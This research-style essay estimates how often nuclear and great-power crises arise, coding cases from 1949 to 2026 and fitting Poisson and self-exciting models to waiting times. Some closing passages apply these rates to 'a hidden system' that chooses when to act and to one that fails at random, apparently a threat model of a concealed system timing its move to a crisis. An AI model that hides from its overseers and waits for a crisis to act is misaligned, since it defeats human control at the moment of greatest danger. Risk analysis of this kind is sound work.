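| Soviet Union and China | Border fighting on the Ussuri River (1969) | 1 |
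| Soviet Union and Israel | War of Attrition (1970) | 1 |
| United States and China | Taiwan Strait (1995) | 1 |
| India and Pakistan | Kashmir (1990), nuclear tests (1998), Kargil (1999), attack on India's parliament (2001) | 4 |

Over the 57 years of coverage, 52 works out to 0.91 a year, and the 20 crises to 0.35. The period should start in 1949, because both sides in a crisis could not have had nuclear weapons before the Soviet test that year. That leaves 53 calendar years and a rate of 0.38 a year, or one crisis every two years and eight months.

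The United States and the Soviet Union account for 13 of the 20 crises, a rate of 0.30 a year from 1949 to 1991. The four between India and Pakistan give a rate of 0.33 a year from 1990 to 2001, but this is inflated because the period begins in a year with a crisis. Beginning it two years earlier gives 0.29. Two very different rivalries produced nuclear crises at about the same rate, although four cases are too few to show that other rivals would do so.

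### Disputed cases

Several crises fit Kroenig's rule but not most people's idea of a nuclear crisis. The 1970 dispute over the Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos ended within weeks without violence. In Angola, the superpowers armed opposing sides in a civil war in which Cuban and South African troops fought but American and Soviet troops did not.

Whether Cienfuegos and Angola belong in the count depends on what the count is for. Both had a nuclear-armed state on each side, so both are nuclear crises by the definition used here. But they are weaker examples of a crisis in which leaders feel threatened and short of time. Cienfuegos partly fits that description, since a submarine base would have changed the nuclear threat to the United States. Angola hardly fits it, because leaders in Washington and Moscow had months to decide and neither country was in danger.

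Whether some other crises count depends on which states had nuclear weapons at the time. India had tested a device in 1974, but neither India nor Pakistan openly tested weapons until May 1998, so a count limited to declared arsenals would exclude the Kashmir crisis of 1990. Israel has never declared its arsenal, and if it is left out, the War of Attrition crisis has only one nuclear-armed party. That crisis also took place during a war, so anyone excluding intra-war crises would need to check how it is coded.

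The list also lacks some well-known incidents, including the U-2 and flight 007 near crises and the April 2001 collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter.

| Rule | Crises, 1949–2001 | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kroenig's full list | 20 | 0.38 |
| Without Cienfuegos and Angola | 18 | 0.34 |
| Without undeclared arsenals (Kashmir and the War of Attrition) | 18 | 0.34 |
| Without all four | 16 | 0.30 |
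| Great powers on both sides | 15 | 0.28 |
| Full list plus the U-2 and flight 007 near crises | 22 | 0.42 |

No single decision in the table changes the rate by more than about a quarter, and the highest rate is one and a half times the lowest. Disagreement about individual cases therefore matters much less than whether we count crises, pairs or dyads, which can change the rate by a factor of 2.6.

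### After the Cold War

Kroenig's list ends in 2001, two decades before the ICB data do. Between 2002 and 2021, at least six confrontations between nuclear-armed states are candidates for inclusion. India and Pakistan had three, after the Mumbai attacks of 2008, the Uri attack of 2016 and the Pulwama bombing of 2019. India and China had two, at Doklam in 2017 and in Ladakh in 2020. The sixth was between the United States and North Korea in 2017. Whether each counts as a crisis depends on how ICB coded it, which is recorded in the files that accompany the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*. The rate for 1949–2021 is 0.27 crises a year if none of the six qualifies and 0.36 if all of them do.

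| Crises with | Cold War | After the Cold War, to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed states on both sides | 16 in 1949–1991, or 0.37 a year | 4 to 10 in 1992–2021, or 0.13 to 0.33 a year |
| Great powers on both sides | At least 17 in 1946–1991, or 0.37 a year | At least 1 in 1992–2021, or 0.03 a year |

After the Cold War, nuclear crises may have become somewhat rarer or continued at nearly the same rate, but great-power crises became much rarer. At the Cold War rate, 30 years would have produced about 11 great-power crises, and the lists contain one, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995. That result would still hold if the lists had missed a few crises, or if they counted a doubtful case such as Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, when the United States supported Ukraine without fighting.

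The two rows differ because of India, which was a party to three of the four nuclear crises that Kroenig lists after 1991 and to five of the six later candidates. The recent worldwide rate of nuclear crises is therefore mostly a rate for South Asia. It is the wrong rate for estimating the risk of a war between the United States and China or Russia, but an estimate of the risk of any nuclear war needs to include India and Pakistan.

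Part of the fall in great-power crises may come from a change in how great powers confront each other. Wilkenfeld and Quinn report an increase in "gray zone" crises, which fall between war and peace and in which major powers spar indirectly or through proxies. A strict rule about sides tends to exclude these crises, but applying it to the Cold War would also remove proxy conflicts such as Angola and lower the earlier rate. A fair comparison requires the same rule for both periods and for any crises added from after 2021.

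### Grave threats and serious violence

Beardsley and colleagues treat a crisis as high-stakes for a state if that state perceives a threat of grave damage or a threat to its existence. In the last step of the count, an estimator should apply this measure only to the nuclear-armed states, not to smaller states in the same crisis.

A filter for violence also has to separate fighting between nuclear-armed states from other fighting. At least nine of Kroenig's 20 crises included serious fighting, but in six of them (Korea, Suez, the Six-Day War, the Yom Kippur War, Angola and Afghanistan) nuclear-armed opponents did not openly fight each other. They did in the other three, which were the Ussuri River clashes of 1969, the War of Attrition (Israeli pilots shot down Soviet-flown aircraft in July 1970) and the Kargil conflict of 1999. Soviet pilots also fought American ones over Korea, but secretly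 and only from November 1950, some months after the invasion that opened the crisis.

Three cases in 53 years is about one every 18 years. Two of the later candidates would also count if ICB coded them as crises. Indian and Pakistani aircraft fought in February 2019, and Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another in Ladakh in June 2020. Including both makes five cases in 73 years, or about one every 15 years.

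Serious violence is about three times as common in nuclear crises if attacks on proxies count as it is if only direct fighting counts. When Beardsley and colleagues coded how states responded to a crisis, they counted attacks on an adversary's proxy as violence, along with attacks on the adversary itself. By that standard, Angola was a violent crisis between the superpowers.

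## Crises since 2021, coded by the same rules

The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data end in December 2021, less than two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, and the project still listed version 16 as its newest release in June 2026. Estimating today's rate therefore requires coding later cases by hand. This coding has to rely on press reports, official statements and early analyses, without the leaders' papers that ICB's coders use, so the estimate should be a range.

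### The procedure, applied to India and Pakistan in 2025

1. Find the event that first made a government see a crisis, and date it.
2. For each government separately, look for evidence of ICB's three conditions: threat, limited time and likely hostilities.
3. Record the worst violence, when it began, and whether a war was already under way.
4. Find the date on which the last government's sense of danger fell back towards normal.
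5. Only then apply the great-power and nuclear tests. A coder who already knows that a case would count is more likely to find a crisis in it.
6. Mark every coding that another careful person could have decided differently. Resolve all of these against inclusion for the low count and in favour for the high count.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a good practice case because it was short and analysts have described it in detail. The main account used here, the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), appeared 18 days after the ceasefire and describes itself as a first draft.

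On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, nearly all of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and the next day suspended the Indus Waters Treaty, which governs the rivers the two countries share. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to divert the water as an act of war. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. The two sides then fought with aircraft, drones, missiles and artillery until a ceasefire on 10 May.

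| Item | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Pahalgam attack, 22 April | Suspension of the water treaty, 23 April |
| Who carried out the trigger | A non-state group | India |
| Perceived source of the threat | Pakistan | India |
| Gravity of threat | Territorial (3) | Territorial (3) or grave damage (5) |
| Finite time to respond | Yes: India had struck back within two weeks of the attacks of 2016 and 2019 | Yes: Pakistan had to prepare for a strike that could come any day |
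| High probability of hostilities | Yes: the debate was about the form and scale of the response | Yes: by 1 May authorities in Pakistani-administered Kashmir had closed religious schools for fear of strikes |
| Nuclear-armed | Yes | Yes |

The crisis as a whole is coded as starting on 22 April and ending on 10 May, with serious clashes (3), violence after the crisis began (4) and no intra-war crisis (1). Several of these codes are open to dispute.

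The Pahalgam case can qualify even though no government admitted to the attack, because ICB records who carried out the triggering act separately from the state that leaders see as the source of the threat. For example, in the Lebanon/Iraq Upheaval of 1958, domestic opponents triggered Lebanon's crisis, but its leaders saw Egypt as the threat. India's leaders similarly saw Pakistan as the threat in 2025. The date of Pakistan's trigger is less certain, but the start date of the crisis does not depend on it, because the crisis began when India perceived one.

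India waited 15 days before it struck. The Council on Foreign Relations' *President's Inbox Recap* calls the delay unexplained, but two weeks of preparation count as a finite time to respond.

The level of violence is harder to code. Fewer than 200 people died, well below the 1,000 combat deaths that political scientists usually require to call a conflict a war, so "serious clashes" is the natural choice. But *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn 2026) describes the fighting as the first large-scale aerial combat and exchange of missiles and drones between nuclear-armed states. The crisis counts as having escalated if an estimator defines escalation as serious clashes, but not if they define it as full-scale war.

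The timing code may not show the escalation at all. Brecher and Wilkenfeld define it by violence in general, which includes the Pahalgam attack, so an official coder might reasonably decide that violence triggered the crisis (3). Anyone estimating whether a crisis led to fighting between states should use the date of the first Indian strike.

The ceasefire gives the earliest plausible end date. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* reports that the two countries still disagree about who asked for it. Their leaders may have felt in danger for some time afterwards, so the crisis lasted at least 18 days. Counting from the first strike would make the window three days long.

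The crisis meets the nuclear test because both states have nuclear weapons and were parties to the confrontation, regardless of what they did with those weapons. On the morning of 10 May Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the arsenal, and hours later the defence minister said the nuclear option was "not on the cards", according to Dawn's *TIMELINE*. India had just struck the Nur Khan air base, which the National Bureau of Asian Research's *The May 2025 India-Pakistan Conflict* places a short distance from the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. The Stimson Center found no evidence that India had hit a nuclear site, and judged that open nuclear signalling was lower than in many earlier crises between the two. These details bear on the gravity of the threat and are the best argument for giving Pakistan a 5.

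The case does not meet the great-power test because neither India nor Pakistan is a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The United States took part as a mediator. On 9 May Vice-President JD Vance called the Indian prime minister to warn him of a high probability of dramatic escalation.

A coder has to judge each government's perceptions from that government's point of view. Pakistan denied launching drones at India on the night of 7 May, so when India retaliated the next morning, the Pakistani public saw it as a new act of aggression. *One Year After Pahalgam* (Pervaiz 2026) compares the two countries' accounts because their differences could affect the next crisis. For now, a coder can compare only what the governments said in public.

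### The candidates, January 2022 to December 2026

As before, a state counts only if it was itself a party to the confrontation. "Doubtful" means a reasonable coder could decide either way.

| Began | Confrontation | Tests passed | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Russia's invasion of Ukraine, with NATO states backing Ukraine | Both, doubtful | Whether the United States, Britain and France were parties |
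| August 2022 | Chinese military exercises around Taiwan | Both, doubtful | Whether leaders expected fighting |
| Autumn 2022 | Fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | Both, doubtful | Whether it was separate from the invasion |
| January 2024 | Iranian and Pakistani strikes on each other's territory | Neither | None that affects the result |
| April 2024 | Iranian and Israeli strikes on each other, resumed in October | Neither | Whether it was one crisis or two |
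| November 2024 | Ukraine's first use of American long-range missiles inside Russia, and Russia's reply with a new ballistic missile | Both, doubtful | Whether it was separate from the invasion |
| April 2025 | India and Pakistan | Nuclear only | Level of violence; end date |
| June 2025 | Israel and the United States against Iran | Neither | None that affects the result |
| September 2025 | Russian drones over Poland | Neither | Whether nuclear-armed allies should count |
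| November 2025 | China and Japan, over Taiwan | Neither | Whether Japan is a great power; whether leaders expected fighting |
| February 2026 | The United States and Israel against Iran | Neither | Whether Russia was a party |
| July 2026 | Ukraine and Iran, over a ship in the Caspian Sea | Neither | Whether leaders expected fighting |

Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the most important doubtful case. Ukraine is not a great power and has no nuclear weapons, so the war passes the tests only if one of Ukraine's nuclear-armed supporters counts as a party to it. The United States, Britain and France armed Ukraine and imposed sanctions on Russia, but they did not enter the fighting. Kroenig's list of nuclear crises includes Angola and Afghanistan, where the United States also backed one side from outside the war. A count meant to be compared with Kroenig's should therefore include Ukraine, but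 a count limited to crises in which leaders expected their own forces to fight could leave it out.

Russia began massing troops near Ukraine in 2021. If ICB's coders dated the trigger to that build-up, version 16 may already include the crisis, and anyone who adds it by hand could count it twice.

The Taiwan case is less clear. In August 2022 China fired missiles over and around Taiwan during military exercises, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. Kroenig's list includes the 1995 crisis, which grew out of a similar dispute over a visit to the United States by Taiwan's president. That precedent favours including the 2022 case, but the exercises ended after about a week without a clash, and it is unclear whether leaders in Washington or Beijing thought one was likely.

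About twenty Russian drones entered Polish airspace on the night of 9 September 2025, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Like Turkey in 2015, Poland has nuclear-armed allies but no nuclear weapons, so the same rule excludes this case.

The dispute between China and Japan began in November 2025, when the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. China replied mainly with travel and trade restrictions, although Japan later accused Chinese fighters of aiming radar at its aircraft. Japan is a great power on the Correlates of War list but is not a permanent member of the Security Council. Even if Japan counts as a great power, this looks more like a near crisis, because neither government seems to have expected to fight.

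The fighting with Iran is by far the most violent of the cases that fail both tests. The current war began on 28 February 2026, according to The Delaware Dispatch's *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers* (2026). The case fails because Iran is not a great power and has no nuclear weapons. It could pass both tests if American leaders came to see Russia as an opponent in the war. Ukraine's president has claimed that Russia is giving Iran satellite images of American bases, according to UA.News' *The World Is Closer to World War III*, a summary of a New York Times article. So far, though, there is little sign that American leaders see Russia as an opponent in the war. The political scientist Paul Poast, quoted in Fraza's *NYT попередила про ризик початку Третьої світової* (2026), says that Russia and the United States are doing practically everything except fighting each other directly.

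### One long crisis or several

Researchers who study civil wars face the same problem. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that anyone listing wars must decide which fighting belongs to the same war (aggregation) and when a pause ends it (continuity). When they repeated several studies with their own data for 1945 to 2016, some important results changed.

The war in Ukraine could be coded as one crisis or several, and there are precedents for both. *Introducing ICBe Dataset*, which is based on ICB's case narratives, treats the events of 2014 in Crimea and the Donbas as a single crisis. But Brecher and Wilkenfeld refer to the "Korean War crises of 1950-53" in the plural, and their rules allow a new crisis within a war at a turning point, such as the likely entry of a major power or the introduction of new weapons.

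Two episodes in the Ukraine war might qualify as new crises. According to Bunn, American agencies in the autumn of 2022 put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons at 50% if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea. In November 2024 Ukraine fired American long-range missiles at targets inside Russia for the first time, and Russia responded with a type of ballistic missile it had not used before. The spread of fighting to a new place is a weaker reason to code a new crisis than the appearance of a new danger. Ukrainian sea drones extended the war geographically when they hit Russian ships in the Libyan port of Benghazi on 22 November 2026, but Russia and Ukraine were already fighting.

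Both episodes would be intra-war crises, which a count of windows normally leaves out. But Russia and the United States were still at peace with each other, and the great-power count is about war between them. Including the episodes in the high count is therefore defensible, as long as the estimator treats similar episodes in earlier wars the same way.

A ceasefire can make it unclear whether to count one crisis or two, as in the war with Iran. By mid-June 2026 the United States and Iran had reached an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz (Gulf News, *US–Iran nuclear timeline*). In early July the United States struck Iran again in retaliation for attacks on commercial ships (ABC News, *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down*, 2026), and President Trump called the ceasefire "over" (Mandt, *What has happened between US and Iran since MOU signing?*, 2026). The July fighting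 began a second crisis if leaders on both sides had relaxed in June, but it continued the first if they had expected the agreement to fail.

The US-Iran crisis had not ended by early December. The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly* cites American officials who described the heaviest exchanges since the summer, and CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that an American blockade was still in force. An estimate of how often crises arise should include an unfinished crisis, but averages of durations or outcomes should leave it out until it ends.

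Dividing a long war into several crises changes the arrival rate, but the choice of end date can have a much larger effect on the share of time spent in crisis. If Ukraine is one nuclear crisis that began with the invasion and hasn't ended, a crisis has been under way for about 97% of the time since January 2022. If the only qualifying crisis was between India and Pakistan, the share is 1%. A middle option is to end the Ukraine crisis when American and Russian leaders stopped expecting to fight each other, but that date is a guess until their records become available.

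### Low and high counts

The low count includes only the case that clearly passes. The high count treats every coding marked "doubtful" as a pass and counts the two later episodes in Ukraine as separate crises. The middle count includes Ukraine and Taiwan once each, which is closest to Kroenig's practice.

| Crises with | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great powers on both sides | 0, or none a year | 2, or 0.4 a year | 4, or 0.8 a year |
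| Nuclear-armed states on both sides | 1, or 0.2 a year | 3, or 0.6 a year | 5, or 1.0 a year |

The rates treat January 2022 to December 2026 as five full years. Counting nuclear-armed allies as parties would add the drones over Poland to both rows, and counting Japan as a great power would add at most one case to the first row.

Nuclear crises began at a rate of 0.38 a year between 1949 and 2001, or about two every five years. Neither the middle count of three nor the low count of one is far enough from two to show that the rate has changed. A single disputed coding changes the recent rate by 0.2 a year, so that rate is too uncertain to use without the longer record.

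There were 20 to 26 nuclear crises from 1949 to 2021. Adding the one to five since then gives 21 to 31 in 78 years, or 0.27 to 0.40 a year, compared with 0.27 to 0.36 through 2021. This combined rate is less uncertain than one based on the recent cases alone.

The great-power rate depends more on how the recent cases are coded. The earlier lists contain one great-power crisis between 1992 and 2021, so the total for 1992 to 2026 is between one and five in 35 years, or 0.03 to 0.14 a year. Even the high figure is well below the Cold War rate of 0.37. But someone who thinks the world changed in 2022, and so counts only the years from then on, could defend any rate from almost zero to twice the Cold War rate.

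Direct fighting between nuclear-armed opponents is easier to identify. If the disputed cases of 2019 and 2020 count, the May 2025 conflict was the sixth case since 1949, an average of about one every 13 years. The Stimson Center uses a stricter standard and counts three: the Soviet–Chinese clashes of 1969, Kargil in 1999 and the 2025 conflict. It leaves out the 2020 deaths in Ladakh because neither side used firearms.

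### Why recent events tend to be over-counted

The table leaves out two recent incidents between nuclear-armed states because neither seems to have made leaders expect a war. Indian and Chinese soldiers brawled on their border near Tawang in December 2022, and the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Recent incidents are easy to remember, and the news often calls them crises whether or not leaders expected to fight. Kroenig's list likewise leaves out the spy-plane collision of 2001.

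The International Crisis Behavior Project (ICB) added only 15 crises for 2008 to 2013, across nearly 200 states. The table above has 12 candidates in five years from just a handful of rivalries. These years were probably unusually dangerous, and some of the 12 would probably not meet ICB's conditions.

Having more detail also tends to make coders split one crisis into several. A coder today can follow the war in Ukraine day by day and will see many separate scares in it, while someone looking back at the superpowers' involvement in Angola sees one crisis, partly because the smaller alarms have been forgotten.

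Annual conflict totals can add to the impression of a sudden rise. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded two armed conflicts between states in 2023, four in 2024 and eight in 2025, the most since its series began in 1946, according to Fraza. These figures are evidence that the world has become more violent, but they do not add up to 14 new conflicts, because the programme counts a conflict again in each year it remains active. Of the four 2025 conflicts that UA.News names (Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel, India–Pakistan and Israel–Syria), only India–Pakistan clearly passes the nuclear test.

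The coding can also miss crises or understate how serious they were. Some crises may still be secret. The American estimate of a 50% chance of nuclear use became widely known only in 2024, so a coder working from the newspapers of 2022 would have underestimated how worried officials were.

To measure the net error, an estimator can code five years that ICB has already covered in the same way, listing candidates from newspapers printed at the time, and compare the list with ICB's. The coder should not look at ICB's list first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the newspaper list has ten nuclear crises, and that ICB's list has four of those plus one the newspapers missed. The true total is then five, half the newspaper total, and the estimator has a reason to halve a list of recent candidates compiled in the same way.

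## Turning counts into waiting times

A count of past crises gives an average rate, but turning that rate into a waiting time requires a model of how crises arise. The usual choice is the Poisson model, which assumes that events occur independently and at a constant rate. Neither assumption is quite true of crises, because one crisis can change the chance of another soon after, and the 1960s and the 2020s have not been equally prone to them. The model still gives a useful first answer and shows which corrections matter.

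### The Poisson model

If we divide a period of T years into n short intervals, the chance that a crisis begins in a given interval is about λT/n. The chance that none begins in the whole period is then about (1 − λT/n)^n, which approaches exp(−λT) as the intervals get shorter. The chance of at least one crisis within T years is therefore 1 − exp(−λT). Adding up the chance of still waiting at each future moment gives a mean wait of 1/λ years.

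At a rate of λ = 0.5 crises a year, the mean wait is two years, and the chance of at least one crisis is 39% in one year and 92% in five. The median wait is shorter, about 1.4 years, because a few long waits raise the mean.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) point out in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that a rate can be any number from zero upwards, while a probability cannot exceed 1. People often mistake the rate for a probability. The two are almost equal when events are rare, but a rate of 0.5 a year means a 39% chance of at least one event in a year, and a rate of 1 means a 63% chance.

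The model is also memoryless, so even after three years without a crisis, the mean wait for the next one is still two years. A hidden system's expected wait therefore doesn't depend on when the system comes into existence.

The table applies the formula to the rates counted earlier.

| Crises and period | Rate per year | Mean wait, years | Chance in 1 year | Chance in 5 years | Chance in 10 years |
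|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power, 1992–2026, low | 0.03 | 33 | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| Great-power, 1992–2026, high | 0.14 | 7.1 | 13% | 50% | 75% |
| Great-power, Cold War | 0.37 | 2.7 | 31% | 84% | 98% |
| Nuclear, 1949–2026, low | 0.27 | 3.7 | 24% | 74% | 93% |
| Nuclear, 1949–2026, high | 0.40 | 2.5 | 33% | 86% | 98% |
| Nuclear, 2022–2026, low | 0.2 | 5 | 18% | 63% | 86% |
| Nuclear, 2022–2026, high | 1.0 | 1 | 63% | 99% | Over 99% |

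At either rate from the long record, a new nuclear crisis is likely within five years. Based on the record since 1992, the chance of a new great-power crisis in that time is 14% or 50%, depending on how the disputed cases are coded.

### Putting an interval on the rate

Estimating the waiting time requires the range of rates that could plausibly have produced the count. The low count of great-power crises since January 2022 is zero, which taken alone would imply an infinite wait, but a true rate of 0.3 a year would produce no crises in five years about 22% of the time.

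The lower limit of the standard 95% interval is the yearly rate at which a count at least as high as the one observed would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the rate at which a count at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. For n crises in T years, the spreadsheet formulas are CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2n)/(2T) for the lower limit and CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2n+2)/(2T) for the upper. If n is zero, the lower limit is zero.

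| Crises | Count | Years | Rate per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power, 2022–2026, low | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 to 0.74 |
| Nuclear, 2022–2026, low | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.005 to 1.1 |
| Nuclear, 2022–2026, middle | 3 | 5 | 0.6 | 0.12 to 1.8 |
| Great-power, 1992–2026, low | 1 | 35 | 0.03 | 0.001 to 0.16 |
| Great-power, 1992–2026, high | 5 | 35 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| Nuclear, 1949–2026, low | 21 | 78 | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.41 |
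| Nuclear, 1949–2026, high | 31 | 78 | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.56 |

These intervals allow for chance but not for disagreement about which cases count. A simple way to include both is to take the lower limit of the low count's interval and the upper limit of the high count's. For nuclear crises this gives 0.17 to 0.56 a year, or a mean wait of 1.8 to 6 years. For great-power crises since 1992 it gives a mean wait of three years to more than a thousand. The upper figure is so large because the low count is a single case, which barely limits how low the rate could be.

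When no events have occurred, dividing 3 by the number of years observed gives a rough upper limit on the annual rate, with 95% confidence. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) does an equivalent calculation for a nuclear war between the United States and Russia that begins by mistake. None had occurred in the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, which puts the upper limit at about 8% a year. That record is therefore compatible with a rate as high as one such war every 12 or 13 years.

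An uncertain rate also lengthens the expected wait. Suppose an estimator thinks λ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 crises a year. The mean wait is ten years in the first case and just over one in the second, an average of 5.6 years, and the average chance of a crisis within five years is 69%. Using the average rate of 0.5 would wrongly give a two-year wait and a 92% chance. The right procedure is to calculate the wait for each plausible rate and then average the results.

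### Testing the model

A constant-rate model does not fit the ICB data when crises of all kinds are counted together. The data include 216 crises in the 32 years from 1963 to 1994 and 84 in the 25 years from 1995 to 2019. At a constant rate, there would have been about 168 in the first period and 132 in the second, and chance would rarely move either count by more than 20. Each actual count differs from its expected value by 48.

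The assumption of a constant rate fails for great-power crises too. Of the 18 found between 1946 and 2021, 17 began by the end of 1991. If the rate had been constant, the chance of finding at most one from 1992 to 2021 would be about 0.15%. Adding the high count for 2022 to 2026 raises the corresponding chance to about 4%, so the case for a change in the rate depends partly on how one codes Ukraine and Taiwan.

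Nuclear crises fit a Poisson process better. Kroenig's list has no new crisis in 34 of the 53 years from 1949 to 2001, one in 18 years, and two in 1970. A Poisson process with the same average would produce about 36 years with none, 14 with one and 3 with more than one. The gaps between starting years average 2.7 years, and the longest is six. If nuclear crises came in clusters, there would be more years with several crises and more long gaps. The record is slightly more even than a Poisson process would produce. However, 20 cases are too few to reveal moderate clustering, and coders who merge neighbouring incidents into one crisis remove some of the shortest gaps.

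Researchers have tested the timing of wars more thoroughly. The English physicist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the 1940s that wars arrive as a Poisson process. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) tested this on the 95 interstate wars that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823 to 2003. The delays between the starts of successive wars ranged from 0 to 18 years and averaged 1.91 years, which corresponds to about 0.52 wars a year.

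Clauset fitted the model's predicted distribution to the delays of a year or more. Of the artificial histories he generated from the fitted model, 13% matched it as poorly as the real history did, so the data gave no strong reason to reject the model. He also examined the "long peace" after the Second World War. Large wars, with at least 26,625 battle deaths, began about every 6.2 years from 1823 to 1939 and about every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. In simulations with no change in the underlying process, a 64-year stretch at least as quiet occurred 62% of the time. The quiet would have to last about another century to be statistically significant evidence of a change.

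*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), by Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, reaches a similar result over a longer period. It finds that very large armed conflicts between 1500 and 2015 are consistent with a constant-rate Poisson process and show no trend.

These results support a constant rate less strongly than they may seem to. Clauset notes that 95 wars give his tests limited power, and that the process could have changed, though not dramatically. A test like his could easily miss a halving of the rate, which would matter to anyone planning for the next five years.

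### Why wars need not behave like crises

Because only some crises lead to war, the timing of wars can hide clustering among crises. Suppose crises come in bursts of three and each has a 1 in 10 chance of ending in war, independently of the others. Fewer than 3% of the bursts would produce two or more wars, so the wars would look almost independent despite the clustering of the crises.

Pooling has a similar effect. Clauset counts wars across the whole world, and combining many unrelated rivalries produces a series that looks random even if each rivalry has its own pattern. He suggests that wars may have become rarer among European powers and more common elsewhere, and that the two trends may have balanced out by coincidence. If so, we could infer little about the United States and China from a steady world total. He also observes that military disputes seem to have become more frequent while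 the rate of wars has shown no clear trend, which is direct evidence that lesser confrontations can follow a different trend from wars.

### Clustering and recurring rivalries

The pattern is very different for individual pairs of states. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured 2,369 gaps from the end of one conflict to the start of the next between the same two states, using disputes and wars from 1816 to 2014. The Poisson model predicts that the number of gaps falls exponentially as their length increases. For gaps of between about 250 days and 55 years, the number fell much more slowly, following a power law, so there were many short gaps and also many very long ones.

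The fitted curve implies that, among pairs that fight again within 55 years, about 27% of those at peace for one year will fight in the following year, compared with about 7% of those at peace for ten years. The longer a pair has been at peace, the less likely it is to fight in the next year. Some of this pattern could come from combining pairs that fight often with pairs that rarely fight, although Okamoto and colleagues tested the gaps within individual pairs and concluded that these also follow the power law.

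A self-exciting process, or Hawkes process, models clustering directly. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) defines its rate as a constant background rate, ν, plus a temporary increase after each event. *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events* (2024) uses a version of this model for daily counts of violence. If each crisis sets off α further crises on average, the total rate is ν/(1 − α). Here α must be below 1, or the number of crises would grow without limit.

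Suppose λ is still 0.5 a year, but half of all crises are after-effects of earlier ones. The background rate is then 0.25 a year, and each crisis sets off half a crisis on average. Starting from a quiet moment, the mean wait for the next crisis is four years instead of two. The chance of a crisis is 22% within one year instead of 39%, and 71% within five years instead of 92%. After a crisis, the next one tends to come sooner than the simple model predicts. Clustering also makes the intervals in the table above too narrow, because ten crises in three clusters provide less information than ten independent ones.

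Severe crises may or may not cluster this strongly. *Parsimonious Hawkes Processes for temporal networks modelling* (2025) fitted a self-exciting model to militarised disputes and found that they sometimes followed each other quickly between India and Pakistan and between Iran and Pakistan. But the model's time scales were half a day, two weeks and two months, and disputes that close together would often count as one crisis in ICB. Kroenig's list shows no clustering worldwide, but three of its four crises between India and Pakistan began between 1998 and 2001. An estimate of the wait should therefore use a separate rate for each main rivalry, taking account of how recently it had a crisis, and then add the rates.

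### Changing rates and rapid AI progress

The rate may also change as the world changes. The Cold War figure for great-power crises is about 11 times the figure for 1992 to 2021, so the estimated wait depends largely on which period is used. Someone unsure which period the future will resemble can take a weighted average of the waiting times for each, as in the example with rates of 0.1 and 0.9.

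Rapid progress in AI might raise the rate. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* considers a period in which AI automates scientific and technical research, so military technology changes very quickly. A state close to building a decisive weapon could not credibly promise never to use it, so a rival might prefer to attack first. Governments would have more secrets about their technology, which would make it harder for them to agree on who is stronger. Leaders would also have to make decisions in situations new to them and their advisers.

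The essay also argues that complete uncertainty about whether such upheaval would raise or lower the risk of war would be bad news. Someone who knew nothing about the details might think it equally likely to cut the risk tenfold or raise it tenfold, and the average of those two outcomes is about five times the present risk. AI could reduce the danger, for example by helping states verify arms agreements or negotiate settlements, but according to the essay, the risks will probably arrive before governments have such tools and trust them.

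There have been too few crises since 2022 to confirm or refute this theoretical argument. It also concerns war rather than crises themselves. Fear of falling behind could cause more crises, make each one more dangerous, or both. Anyone who accepts the argument should divide the increase between λ and the unaided escalation probability, because applying the full increase to both would count it twice.

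The Poisson formula also works for a changing rate if λT is replaced with the number of crises expected over the period. If the rate of nuclear crises rose steadily from 0.3 to 0.9 a year over five years, the expected number would be 3 and the chance of at least one would be 95%. At a constant rate of 0.3 a year, the chance would be 78%.

### The crisis share

The waiting time applies to a system that can choose when to act, while the crisis share, f, applies to one that fails at random. If every crisis lasts D years, a crisis is under way now exactly when at least one began in the past D years. By the same formula as before, f = 1 − exp(−λD), which is close to λD when λD is small. The formula also holds for crises of varying length if D is their mean duration.

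With λ = 0.5 a year and a mean duration of 60 days, or 0.164 years, f is about 8%, so a failure at a random moment would have about an 8% chance of coinciding with a crisis. A system that could wait a year would have a 44% chance of meeting one, including the chance that a crisis is already under way at the start. A system that could wait indefinitely would always meet one. How long a hidden system could wait depends on its exit rate.

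At the long-run rates of 0.27 and 0.40 nuclear crises a year, a crisis would be under way about 4% and 6% of the time, respectively, if crises lasted 60 days on average. If every crisis were as short as the 18-day crisis between India and Pakistan in 2025, the figures would be between 1% and 2%.

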